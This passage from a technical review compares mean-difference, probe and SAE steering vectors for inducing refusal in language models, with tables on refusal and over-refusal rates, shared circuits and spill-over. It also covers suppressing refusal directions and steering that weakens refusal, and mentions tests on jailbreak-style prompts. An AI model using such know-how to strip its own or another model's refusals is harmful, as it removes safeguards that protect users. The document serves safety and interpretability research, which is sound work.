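Joad and colleagues conclude that all eleven directions act as the same control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Their main results are weak evidence for this because, at the strength they chose for Gemma, the model refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the safe ones. Any vector strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything would produce similar numbers.

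The results at lower strengths are more useful. The table covers six of the eleven directions in Gemma 2 9B. Each cell gives the refusal rate followed by the over-refusal rate, each measured on 100 prompts.

| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% |
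| Unsupported requests | 89% / 22% | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% |
| Help with crimes | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Hate speech | 94% / 22% | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% |

At strength 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82% across all eleven directions, so the directions are not interchangeable at a fixed strength. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strengths.

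Most of this difference seems to come from steering strength. The direction for human-like requests at strength 60 and the one for crimes at strength 30 both give an over-refusal rate of 66%, with refusal rates of 100% and 98% respectively. If an engineer tunes the strength of each direction separately, as they would anyway, the trade-offs look similar. This supports the idea that the directions share one underlying control better than the main results do.

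But the table covers only strengths at which refusal is already near its maximum. Refusal is about 90% or more at strength 10, so higher strengths mostly add over-refusal. Under the paper's own rule of taking the smallest strength that gives 90% refusal, 10 would have been enough for ten of the eleven directions.

The unsteered model's rates are also uncertain. By design, refusal and over-refusal should both start at 50% on this test set. But then a weak push toward refusal would have cut over-refusal from 50% to between 20% and 29%, which is hard to believe. The unsteered model probably didn't start at 50% in this experiment. The corresponding results for Llama 3 8B do include an unsteered model, with a refusal rate of 44% and an over-refusal rate of 26%. Those two rates imply an accuracy of 59%, but the listed accuracy is 71%.

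If the Llama rates are right, the directions differ in more than strength. At strength 1, the direction for crimes raises refusal by 16 points and over-refusal by 5, while the one for incomplete requests raises them by 2 and 4. At strength 2.5, the direction for incomplete requests gives 65% refusal and 70% over-refusal, so increasing its strength doesn't help. A deployer who wants more safety refusals should probably start from safety prompts.

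### SAE directions for the same refusals

Joad and colleagues then built an SAE direction for each kind of refusal. They looked at the token just before the reply and ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They averaged the decoder directions of the top ten. Using fewer features gave unstable results, and using more only added noise.

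In Gemma, these directions also raised refusal and over-refusal together. At strength 10, refusal ranged from 54% to 69% and over-refusal from 44% to 52%, close to the intended starting point of 50%. At strength 60, most directions pushed refusal above 90% and over-refusal above 80%. Directions from randomly chosen features had much weaker effects, which did not grow steadily with strength.

At intermediate strengths, the trade-off varied by direction. At strength 30, the direction for inappropriate topics gave 77% refusal and 49% over-refusal, so it had added many wanted refusals with almost no increase in over-refusal. The direction for unsupported requests gave 58% refusal and 56% over-refusal. These figures can't show whether SAE directions are more or less selective than mean differences, because the two experiments on Gemma seem to have started from different rates.

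The Llama results don't support the idea that the different directions act as a single control for refusal. At the highest strength, ten of the eleven SAE directions made the model refuse safe prompts more often than harmful ones. The direction for crimes did worst, making the model refuse 59% of harmful prompts and 98% of safe ones. Increasing the strength of the direction for incomplete requests lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 97% to 77%. The strengths may have been too high for the model to write coherent replies, but that wouldn't explain why it refused safe prompts more often. The SAE came from Llama 3.1 and the mean differences from Llama 3, so the two sets of results may not describe the same model.

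### How close the SAE directions are to the mean differences

To compare the sources, Joad and colleagues took the top refusal features, multiplied each one's decoder direction by its activation on a prompt, and summed the results. Averaged over prompts, the cosine between this reconstruction and the mean difference ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 across the eleven kinds of refusal. This is far higher than the typical cosine between the directions for two kinds of refusal.

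The reconstruction does match the mean difference, but partly because of how it is built. A mean difference is largely a weighted sum of decoder directions, so selecting the features that differ most between the two groups of prompts and adding them back together should recover much of it. Joad and colleagues also steered with a different vector, which gave all ten features equal weight. They do not report how close that vector is to the mean difference, so the high cosines can't be used to explain why both kinds of steering raise refusal.

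Their other explanation is that the eleven kinds of refusal share a core of features. For each kind, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose activation rate differed most between refused and answered prompts. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all eleven lists, depending on the layer. Two lists of 1,000 features chosen at random would share about 61.

However, a list of 1,000 features is long for this purpose. Few features are active on any one token, so many of those listed may have been almost never active on either group of prompts. The difference in their activation between the two groups would be about zero for every kind of refusal, and software that breaks ties in a fixed order would put the same ones on every list. The count would then greatly overstate the shared core. A count over the ten features used for steering would have been more convincing.

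The features' labels provide some evidence that the datasets share features. GPT-4 labelled the top features based on the prompts that activated them most, and seven recurred across the datasets, including features for illicit content and disinformation. But the labels weren't stable. GPT-4 labelled the same feature as malware and doxxing on one set of prompts and as transcribing attached media on another. The feature may represent something that both have in common, or it may just be active on many kinds of request that the model refuses.

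### Different reasons for refusing

The eleven directions differ most clearly in how the steered models word their refusals. Joad and colleagues steered each model on harmful prompts that it already refused, then had a language model classify the reasons given in 25 replies per direction. Gemma normally refuses such prompts on safety grounds. With the direction for unsupported requests, it cited its own limitations in all of its refusals. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered this way replied that it couldn't because it had no body. With the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma claimed not to understand the question in 76% of its refusals.

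The effect was weaker in the other two models. With nine of the eleven directions, Llama cited safety more often than any other reason. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that weren't refusals.

This could reflect the subject of the prompts rather than the kind of refusal, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then computed new directions for Gemma. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of replies citing its limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Only this one of the six rewrites had a large effect. Three others changed four to seven replies out of 50, which could be chance, and two had no effect in the intended direction.

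These differences matter to a deployer even if the refusal rates match. A customer who asks for something dangerous and is told that the request was unclear may rephrase it.

### Whether the vectors act through the same parts of the model

Cheng and colleagues compared a mean-difference vector with two vectors that they trained by gradient descent on example replies. They trained one to make the wanted reply more probable and the other to make it more probable than an unwanted reply. They applied all three at the same layer, layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.10 to 0.42, but each vector made the models refuse at least 97% of 100 harmless instructions.

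They then looked for the connections that carry the effect. Because every attention head and MLP can read what earlier ones added to the residual stream, a model can be drawn as a network with an edge from each component to each later one. Gemma 2 2B has 8,790 such edges from the steering layer onward. The search for the important ones, which together form a circuit, has three steps:

1. Generate a reply with steering and one without, and find the tokens where the model's top prediction differs.
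2. At those tokens, use gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to the steered prediction over the unsteered one.
3. Keep the edges with the largest estimated contributions that form complete paths from the steering layer to the output.

To test a circuit, they steered the model but held every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. The score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(no edges)) / (m(all edges) − m(no edges))

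where m is the score of the steered token minus the score of the unsteered one. A value of 1 means that the circuit carries the whole effect. For the mean difference, about 10% of the edges in Gemma and 11% in Llama were enough to reach 0.85, and all the other edges together carried almost nothing.

The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, measured as the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one. A few edges outside the overlap might still produce most of the steering effect, so Cheng and colleagues also steered with one vector while letting it act only through another vector's circuit. Most of the effect remained, while random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10% of it. This is good evidence that the three vectors work in nearly the same way despite their low cosine similarities.

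Cheng and colleagues also examined how the mean difference acts on attention. An attention head computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and values that determine what it copies from them. The researchers froze each of these at its unsteered level while steering the rest of the model. The table shows how many harmless instructions the models then refused.

| Model | Normal steering | Scores frozen | Values frozen |
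|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 97% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 93% | 51% |

On average across these tests and others that steered against refusal, freezing the attention scores reduced the effect by 8.83%, and freezing the values reduced it by 64%. So the vector mostly changes what the attention heads pass on and has little effect on which tokens they attend to. It also adds much the same content whatever the prompt, which may partly explain why plain steering raises over-refusal.

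For some heads, this added content is easy to interpret. Cheng and colleagues converted it into the words it would promote. For one head in Gemma, all three vectors gave words like "prohibition" and "forbidding". For another, the mean difference and one trained vector gave words about harm, but the other trained vector did not. So the vectors can add somewhat different content even when they act through the same head.

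The three sources were not fully independent, however. Cheng and colleagues generated some of the training replies for the learned vectors by steering the model with the mean difference, so those vectors were partly trained to reproduce its effects. They also tested every vector at the layer where the mean difference worked best. Most importantly, they tested neither probes nor SAE features. Any vector that reliably induces refusal from the same layer may well have to use the same circuit. But a probe's weights are fitted to labels rather than to the model's behaviour, and an SAE feature for a harmful topic may work by changing how the model represents the request, so either could act through a different circuit.

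### The case for several independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has several separate mechanisms. They start from a random vector and train it until adding it makes the model refuse harmless instructions. The training objective also tests whether refusal depends on the direction and penalises changes to the model's ordinary answers.

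They extended this to whole families of directions. A cone is the set of all vectors

v = λ₁·b₁ + λ₂·b₂ + … + λₙ·bₙ, with no λ negative,

where the b's are at right angles to one another. In two dimensions it is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, although a growing share of the directions worked poorly as they added dimensions. Within such a cone, two refusal vectors can have a cosine of zero and both induce refusal.

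Two perpendicular refusal directions can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one such direction, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, which calls two directions representationally independent if suppressing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. When they added this condition to the training, they still found several refusal directions that nearly met it, each less effective than the last. Using several of these directions together weakened refusal more than using one alone, which is consistent with the directions having separate effects.

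This is reasonable evidence against a single direction, but it doesn't establish how many mechanisms there are. Wollschläger and colleagues checked independence only at the last token of harmful prompts. They also trained all the directions toward the same target replies, which they generated by steering with the mean difference. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

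This result and the shared circuits can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues did not select their vectors for independence. Independent directions could also start from different information, such as the topic of a request and the intent behind it, and then feed into the same late components that produce the refusal. Tracing the circuits of representationally independent directions would test this. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions probably start from different information, since both make models refuse but have opposite effects on whether the model calls a request harmful.

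Wollschläger and colleagues also report evidence that refusal directions are not fully interchangeable. On XSTest, steering with their trained direction made the model refuse more harmful requests than steering with the mean difference did, at any given level of over-refusal. The choice of vector can therefore affect specificity even among vectors that all induce refusal.

Most of these experiments used chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that answer without a chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that the chain of thought in reasoning models partly resists steering, so vectors that look interchangeable in a small chat model may not be in a reasoning model.

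## Direct comparisons of specificity and side effects

To compare sources directly, researchers steer the same model with vectors from each and measure both the intended change and the side effects. AxBench, the largest such test, found that the mean difference steers better than an SAE feature or a probe. However, it covers general concepts rather than refusal, and later tests with better-chosen SAE features or different steering strengths have produced different rankings. Evidence on refusal itself is more limited because the available studies compare only two of the three sources at a time and often don't measure over-refusal or lost accuracy.

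### What a fair comparison needs

The vectors should come from the same model, layer and prompts. Otherwise, differences caused by the prompts can be mistaken for differences between the sources. A shared layer can still favour one source, as when Cheng and colleagues tested every vector at the layer that worked best for the mean difference. Testing each source at several layers avoids this bias.

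A fair comparison requires tuning the strength separately for each source, because vectors of equal length can differ greatly in effect. Suppose a model refuses 60% of unsafe prompts and 5% of safe ones. Adding vector A raises these rates to 90% and 14%. Adding vector B, which has the same length, raises them to 70% and 10%. B adds less over-refusal than A (5 points compared with 9), but it also adds only a third as much wanted refusal. If both rates rise in proportion to strength, tripling B brings them to 90% and 20%, so A is more specific at the same refusal rate on unsafe prompts.

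Real effects are rarely proportional to steering strength. For small pushes, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so tripling B would make that side effect about nine times as large. A tester therefore has to try many strengths for each vector and compare side effects where the wanted effect is equal. Another option is to hold the side effect equal and compare the wanted effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did when they fixed the KL divergence and compared the steering effects.

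Researchers should choose the steering strength on different prompts from those they use for the final test. *FaithSteer-BENCH* goes further and keeps each method in one fixed configuration across scenarios. It then tests control on clean prompts, preservation of ability and robustness under stress. This is closer to real deployment, because a deployer can't retune the strength for each request.

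Comparisons also need to check that the steered model still produces coherent text. *REINS* found that some earlier SAE methods reduced harmful replies only because the model's text had collapsed. If a comparison counts only harmful replies, the vector that damages the text most would get the best score.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen ways of controlling a model. The experiments used Gemma 2 2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma 2 9B at layers 20 and 31, with 500 concepts for each task. Typical concepts were the Golden Gate Bridge and terms related to programming errors. The concepts came from automatic labels of SAE features, so each had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it.

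Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o mini wrote the replies with the concept, and the model to be steered wrote those without it. The mean difference may therefore include some of the difference in style between the two models.

For the steering test, each vector was added while the model answered ten instructions at 14 different strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and scored the replies to the other five. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

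score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a vector with no visible effect scores as badly as one that ruins the text.

For detection, each method had to distinguish passages that contained the concept from passages that didn't, some of which used related words in a different sense. The table gives the steering scores, from 0 to 2, and the average AUROC for detection.

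| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average steering | Average detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled data | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
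| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The mean difference steered best of the three sources, but its lead over the SAE features was large only at the earlier layer of each model. The mean difference beat the SAE features on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, so for any one concept, such as refusal, the SAE feature could easily be the better choice.

The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the SAE feature that best separated the two groups, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The detection test may be fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

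Prompting, which here meant putting an instruction written by a language model before the request, beat every kind of steering vector. Adding a vector can still work well. Wu and colleagues trained one by gradient descent to detect and steer at once, and it averaged 0.543, more than twice the mean difference's score.

The SAE features were at a disadvantage, partly because the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B came from the base model, as none existed for the chat version. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels also explain at least part of the low scores. They did apply the features by adding the decoder direction, which scored 0.165 on average, compared with 0.088 for clamping the feature. A version of clamping that never lowered the feature did no better. O'Brien and colleagues clamped their refusal features, so some of the damage in Phi-3 Mini may come from clamping itself. But clamping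 can't fully explain over-refusal, because He and colleagues added their features and still saw a great deal of it.

AxBench measures whether a model can work a concept into a reply that still answers the instruction. It does not measure refusal, which replaces the answer, so even a perfect refusal vector would probably get a low rating for relevance to the instruction. The results are a reason to try the mean difference first, but they provide little evidence about how much over-refusal each source would cause.

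### SAE features chosen for their effect

Arad and colleagues filtered SAE features by output score, which raised the features' AxBench scores above those published for the mean difference in Gemma 2 9B. At layer 20, however, only their strictest threshold reached 0.55, while three looser ones gave 0.33 to 0.37.

A threshold ten times looser than the strictest one removed about 60% of a random sample of Gemma features, so the strictest probably leaves only a minority of the concepts. Someone who wants to steer refusal can't switch to an easier concept if no refusal feature passes the filter.

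*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by a different criterion and found higher steering scores from AxBench's judge in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B. The relative gain was smallest in the largest model. The gains are measured against each SAE's own score before selection, so they can't show whether the selected features outperform a mean difference.

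Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often the text that activates an SAE feature differs in meaning from the output that the feature promotes. They built a software agent to describe the two separately. The meanings differed in 70.7% of the features for which the agent had reliable descriptions of both. If AxBench's labels mostly described what activates a feature, many of its SAE features may have steered toward something other than the labeled concept. Selecting features with the agent worked better on AxBench than filtering by output score.

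Combining many SAE features can help too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compares all three sources on sentiment, detoxification and conflicts between the prompt and what the model has learned. The SAE vectors in the table combine the features whose average activation differs most between wanted and unwanted replies.

| Success rate | No steering | Mean difference | Linear probe | SAE features |
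|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 59.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 62.8% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1% | 60.3% | 42.4% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5% | 42.5% | 44.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 62.5% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 73.8% |

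The SAE vectors did best in five of the six tests, the opposite of AxBench's ranking. Part of the lead may come from stronger steering. In the Llama sentiment test, a fluency measure based on short word sequences fell from 4.43 without steering to 4.37 with the mean difference and 3.98 with the SAE vector. But when the researchers chose SAE features by how much information their activations carried about the behaviour, the success rate was 65.6% with a fluency of 4.26. The probe had nearly the same fluency, 4.30, but a success rate of only 47.6%, so the SAE features seem to have a real advantage on this task.

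The researchers found that advantage with large sets of 100 to 1,500 features. A vector built from that many features is closer to a mean difference with many of its parts removed than to a single feature for danger or refusal. It would also be much harder to inspect than a single feature.

### Mean differences and probes across many strengths

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* compares mean differences and probes at many more steering strengths than AxBench did. It covers 150 concepts, 50 Alpaca prompts and three small chat models, with 1.4 million replies in total. The concepts range from formatting, such as emojis, to tone and persona. None of them is refusal, although a few are close to it, such as including an explicit warning or framing the answer around safety.

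A language model labeled the steering in each reply as too weak if the concept was missing, successful if the reply showed the concept and still answered the prompt, or too strong if the reply no longer made sense as an answer. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers left out prompts on which the unsteered model already showed the concept.

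| Successful replies | Mean difference | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

The probe was slightly ahead in two of the three models. These rates appear to pool all the steering strengths tested, 45 for the mean difference and 18 for the probe. Including more useless strengths for one source would lower its rate, so the small differences in Gemma and Llama mean little. The larger gap in Qwen3 is harder to dismiss, but it could also come from the choice of strengths.

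Even so, the result for Gemma 2 2B is surprising, because in AxBench the probe did far worse than the mean difference in the same model. Differences in the concepts or the scoring could explain the discrepancy, and so could the range of steering strengths. Wu and colleagues scaled every vector to length one and set its strength to multiples of the highest score that its direction gave on a set of texts. Probe directions tend to put little weight on the dimensions along which activations vary most, so their scores can be low. In the toy example, harmful prompts average 1.7 along the probe direction and 3 along the mean difference, so the same multiples would move activations little more than half as far with the probe. If something similar happened in AxBench, the probe's poor result partly reflects weak steering.

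In the newer study's tests on Qwen3 and Gemma, the multiplier a had to be about 20 times as large for the probe as for the mean difference. The probe's range of multipliers in Llama was less than a twentieth of its range in the other two models. Using the same range for every vector and model would leave some vectors with no effect and cause others to produce gibberish.

As steering strength increased, the share of successful replies rose and then fell for both sources. The best strength and the width of the useful range varied widely between concepts and less between prompts. Formatting was the hardest to steer. With the mean difference in Gemma, for example, 12% of replies succeeded for formatting and similar surface features, compared with 30% for tone and style of argument. Refusal has more in common with the second group, so it may be easier to steer than formatting.

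The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of a steered reply. It compares activations with and without steering at several layers. For mean differences, its average F1 score over the three outcomes was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on new ones, where 1 is perfect. It did somewhat worse for probes.

Using the classifier could greatly reduce the compute needed for tuning. When it ranked the strengths for each prompt, trying only the top 20 found about 98% of the successes that a full search found, while generating 11% as many tokens. For refusal, the classifier would need a different definition of success, because the right outcome on a safe prompt is no change.

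### Spill-over into other behaviours

Most of these studies check only whether the steered reply is fluent and relevant. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tests for unintended changes in other behaviours. Its 18 datasets cover topics including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, social behaviour, and moral and political judgement. It applies five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three of the methods start from a mean difference and two from a principal component, so the study does not directly test probes or SAE features.

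They measure the intended effect as a share of the possible improvement:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

The spill-over, which they call entanglement, combines the changes on all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If steering raises the target score from 0.8 to 0.9, the effectiveness is 0.5. If the scores on three other datasets change by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the entanglement is about 0.08, and the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is about 6. Because the changes are squared, an unintended improvement counts as much as an unintended loss of the same size. This suits a test of specificity, since a specific vector should not change the other scores.

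For refusal, the benchmark tests only steering that weakens it, and mean differences gave the best ratios. The ranking differed for other behaviours. On bias, LAT had the best ratio in Gemma (7.1) and Qwen (8.4), compared with 5.2 and 6.9 for the main mean-difference method. On hallucination, no method had a ratio above 1.8 in any of the three models, and several made the target behaviour worse.

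A method can have a high ratio and still steer too weakly to be useful. On bias, even the successful methods closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, so LAT's high ratios reflect a small effect with an even smaller spill-over. The five methods also differ in how and where they apply the vector, so the results don't isolate the effect of the vector's source.

Which behaviours change as a side effect may matter more to a deployer than the ranking. Social behaviours (such as flattering the user) and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points in every case. Studies of refusal vectors usually test for lost ability with MMLU and GSM8K, which could miss the kinds of change that were largest here. O'Brien and colleagues found large losses on both tests when steering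 with an SAE feature, so reasoning can suffer too.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any combination of layer and strength that caused an average KL divergence above 0.1 on harmless prompts. Without this limit, the target effect was larger for some behaviours, but the spill-over often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target kind kept the spill-over low and the target effect about the same. This worked badly for bias because the test prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so steering switched on when it shouldn't have. Borderline requests could cause the same problem for a refusal vector.

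Siu and colleagues did not test steering toward more refusal. They argue that it makes models refuse all prompts, and that the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. The first argument is too strong. Adding a vector at full length can have that effect, but García-Ferrero and colleagues nearly doubled refusals on political questions with minimal effect on general prompts. The second argument holds for plainly worded requests, but models often answer disguised ones, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A version of this benchmark for added refusal is still needed.

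### The three sources side by side

None of the refusal studies meets every condition for a fair comparison. The two that compare probes with mean differences (Im and Li; Zhu and Khalili) leave out over-refusal. Joad and colleagues found similar trade-offs among their mean differences, but their tests of SAE features on Gemma seem to have started from a different refusal rate.

The figures for over-refusal and lost accuracy in the table below come from different models, prompts and levels of effect, so they show what researchers have observed with each source but don't support a ranking. An asterisk marks evidence from concepts other than refusal.

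| | Mean difference | Linear probe | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data needed | Two lists of prompts, often 128 of each; for other behaviours, 100 to 150 pairs gave a stable vector* | The same two lists, with a penalty on the weights if they are short | None to train the SAE; between one prompt and two full lists to find the feature |
| Computing cost | One run per prompt, plus up to about an hour to choose the layer and token | One run per prompt, plus training a small classifier | Small with a published SAE; otherwise billions of tokens of training text |
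| Availability | Any layer of any open model | Any layer of any open model | Only layers with a trained SAE |
| Evidence on refusal itself | Strong: the same recipe worked on 13 chat models | Thin: a few tests, mostly on older Llama models | Moderate: features found in Phi-3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 |
| Average AxBench steering score, out of 2 | 0.239* | 0.098* | 0.165* |
| Over-refusal | 20% to 29% in Gemma 2 9B for six directions at low strength, with an uncertain starting rate | No measurements in the refusal tests | Rose from 6.0% to 40.6% in Phi-3 Mini and from 3.1% to 8.5% in Llama 3.1 8B |
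| Lost accuracy | Unclear: 47.2% on MMLU in Llama 2 7B, with no unsteered score | Unclear: 47.3% on MMLU in Llama 2 7B, with no unsteered score | 10 points on MMLU in Phi-3 Mini and 5 in Llama 3.1 8B |

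## Using one source to refine another

An engineer can combine the three sources. The mean difference is a natural starting point because it usually steers well, but it carries traces of topic and style. An SAE can reduce some of those traces, and a detector can limit steering to requests that look harmful. In recent studies, filtering vectors through an SAE improved steering toward concepts other than refusal, mostly by modest amounts, but none of these studies measured over-refusal. The evidence that a detector makes refusal steering more specific is stronger, although the benefit depends on the detector's error rate.

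### Filtering a mean difference through an SAE

A mean difference is roughly a weighted sum of decoder directions, so an engineer can use an SAE to change the weights. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, do this in five steps. (They are a different team from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal.)

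1. Record activations for texts that show a concept and texts that don't, and run the SAE's encoder on each.
2. Score each feature by how much its average activation differs between the two groups, relative to its variance within them.
3. Take the k features with the highest scores and multiply their activations by a factor m, between 10 and 100. Leave all other features unchanged.
4. Run the decoder and add the reconstruction error back.
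5. Compute a mean difference from the new activations, or train a probe on them.

The score in the second step is

score = |average₁ − average₀| / (variance₁ + variance₀)

The score favours small, consistent differences over large, variable ones. For example, a feature whose averages differ by 2, with a variance of 4 in each group, scores 0.25, while one whose averages differ by 1, with a variance of 0.25 in each group, scores 2.

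For a mean difference, the last three steps amount to one addition:

v' = v + (m − 1)·Σ sⱼ·dⱼ, summed over the k chosen features

Here sⱼ is the difference in feature j's average activation. In the toy example where more harmless prompts ended in a full stop, the mean difference was (2, −1). If the filter picks only the first feature and m is 10, the vector becomes (20, −1), which is about (2.2, −0.1) when rescaled to the original length. The full-stop component remains but is too small to matter much.

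This works only if the unwanted feature gets a low score. If every harmless prompt ended in a full stop and no harmful prompt did, the full-stop feature would have almost no variance within either group, and the filter would amplify it. The same would happen to features that represent violence or crime if every harmful prompt were about one of them. The filter removes noise, but it can't separate refusal from anything else that consistently differs between the two groups.

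The score also depends on the scale of a feature's activations. A feature that activates at 0.5 on 1% of the positive texts, and is otherwise inactive, scores about 2. One that activates at 5 on 80% of them scores 1, although it is clearly the better sign of the concept. Rare, weak features can therefore take places in the top k.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six concepts, not including refusal, in the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B (layer 25) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 20). The table shows how many percentage points steering added, in Llama, to the share of 50 prompts that got the intended kind of reply.

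| Concept | Mean difference | Filtered mean difference | Linear probe | Filtered probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Positive product reviews | 38 | 44 | 18 | 22 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 | 12 | 22 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

Filtering added an average of 6.7 points to the mean difference and 9 points to the probe. Even with that gain, the probe only matched the unfiltered mean difference. In Gemma, the average gains were 1 point for the mean difference and 3.7 points for the probe. Ratings of how relevant the replies were to the topic stayed about the same.

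These gains are small for a test in which each prompt counts for 2 points. Zhao and colleagues also tried 35 combinations of k and m for Llama. They describe one set of data for making the vectors and another for testing them, but no third set for choosing k and m. If they chose the best combination on the test prompts, luck could explain much of the improvement. A separate experiment gives some support to selecting the top k features, because amplifying features outside that group generally made steering less successful.

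### Choosing features by their neighbours

Ranking features one at a time can miss useful ones when an SAE has split a concept among several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, from August 2026, tested such rankings by keeping the top 50 features and replacing the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 partly random sets steered better than the original top 100.

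To fix this, they start with a pool of more features than they need. They go down the ranking, taking each feature along with its nearest neighbours in the pool (those with the most similar decoder directions), until they have enough. They multiply each neighbour's weight by its cosine similarity to the closest of the features it was added for.

They added this step to four existing ways of ranking features and tested each on knowledge conflicts, sentiment and detoxification in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.02 and 4.5 points, averaging 1.4. The largest gain was for detoxification in Llama, from 80.8% to 85.3%, and fluency hardly changed. The consistency is encouraging, but the gains are small and the tests did not include refusal.

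### Choosing features by how often they are active

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, published in November, ignores how strongly features are active and uses only how often. If feature i is active at rate pᵢ in one set of texts and qᵢ in another, the difference between the sets is

jᵢ = H((pᵢ + qᵢ)/2) − ½·H(pᵢ) − ½·H(qᵢ)

where H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the feature's activity reveals about which set a text came from. With logarithms to base 2, rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53 bits, and equal rates give zero.

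Morise estimates how a small push would change these rates by passing the push through the SAE's own encoder. It then adds features to the vector one at a time, choosing whichever brings the rates closest to those of the target texts. It skips any feature that would move the rates too far from those of general text. This helps anyone who wants a vector with a narrow effect, because the other two methods choose features without estimating their side effects.

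In the main test, the model wrote a question about a topic, and steering alone determined which of seven kinds of question it wrote. Morise compared the method with a new implementation of Zhao and colleagues' filter. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Morise's method did better on six of the seven kinds. Among outputs that met a minimum standard of fluency and format, the share of questions asking for evidence rose from 49% with the older filter to 85% with the new method, while the share asking about scope fell from 72.5% to 49.5%. In Gemma 2 9B, the new method did better on five of the seven kinds at each of the two layers tested.

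Morise also ran a safety test, which is more closely related to refusal. The vector pushed activations toward those for harmless replies to harmful requests and away from those for harmful replies. On prompts written to get around safeguards, a language model rated the harmlessness of the replies at 4.47 out of 5 without steering and 4.86 with the vector. The other steering methods scored between 4.65 and 4.79.

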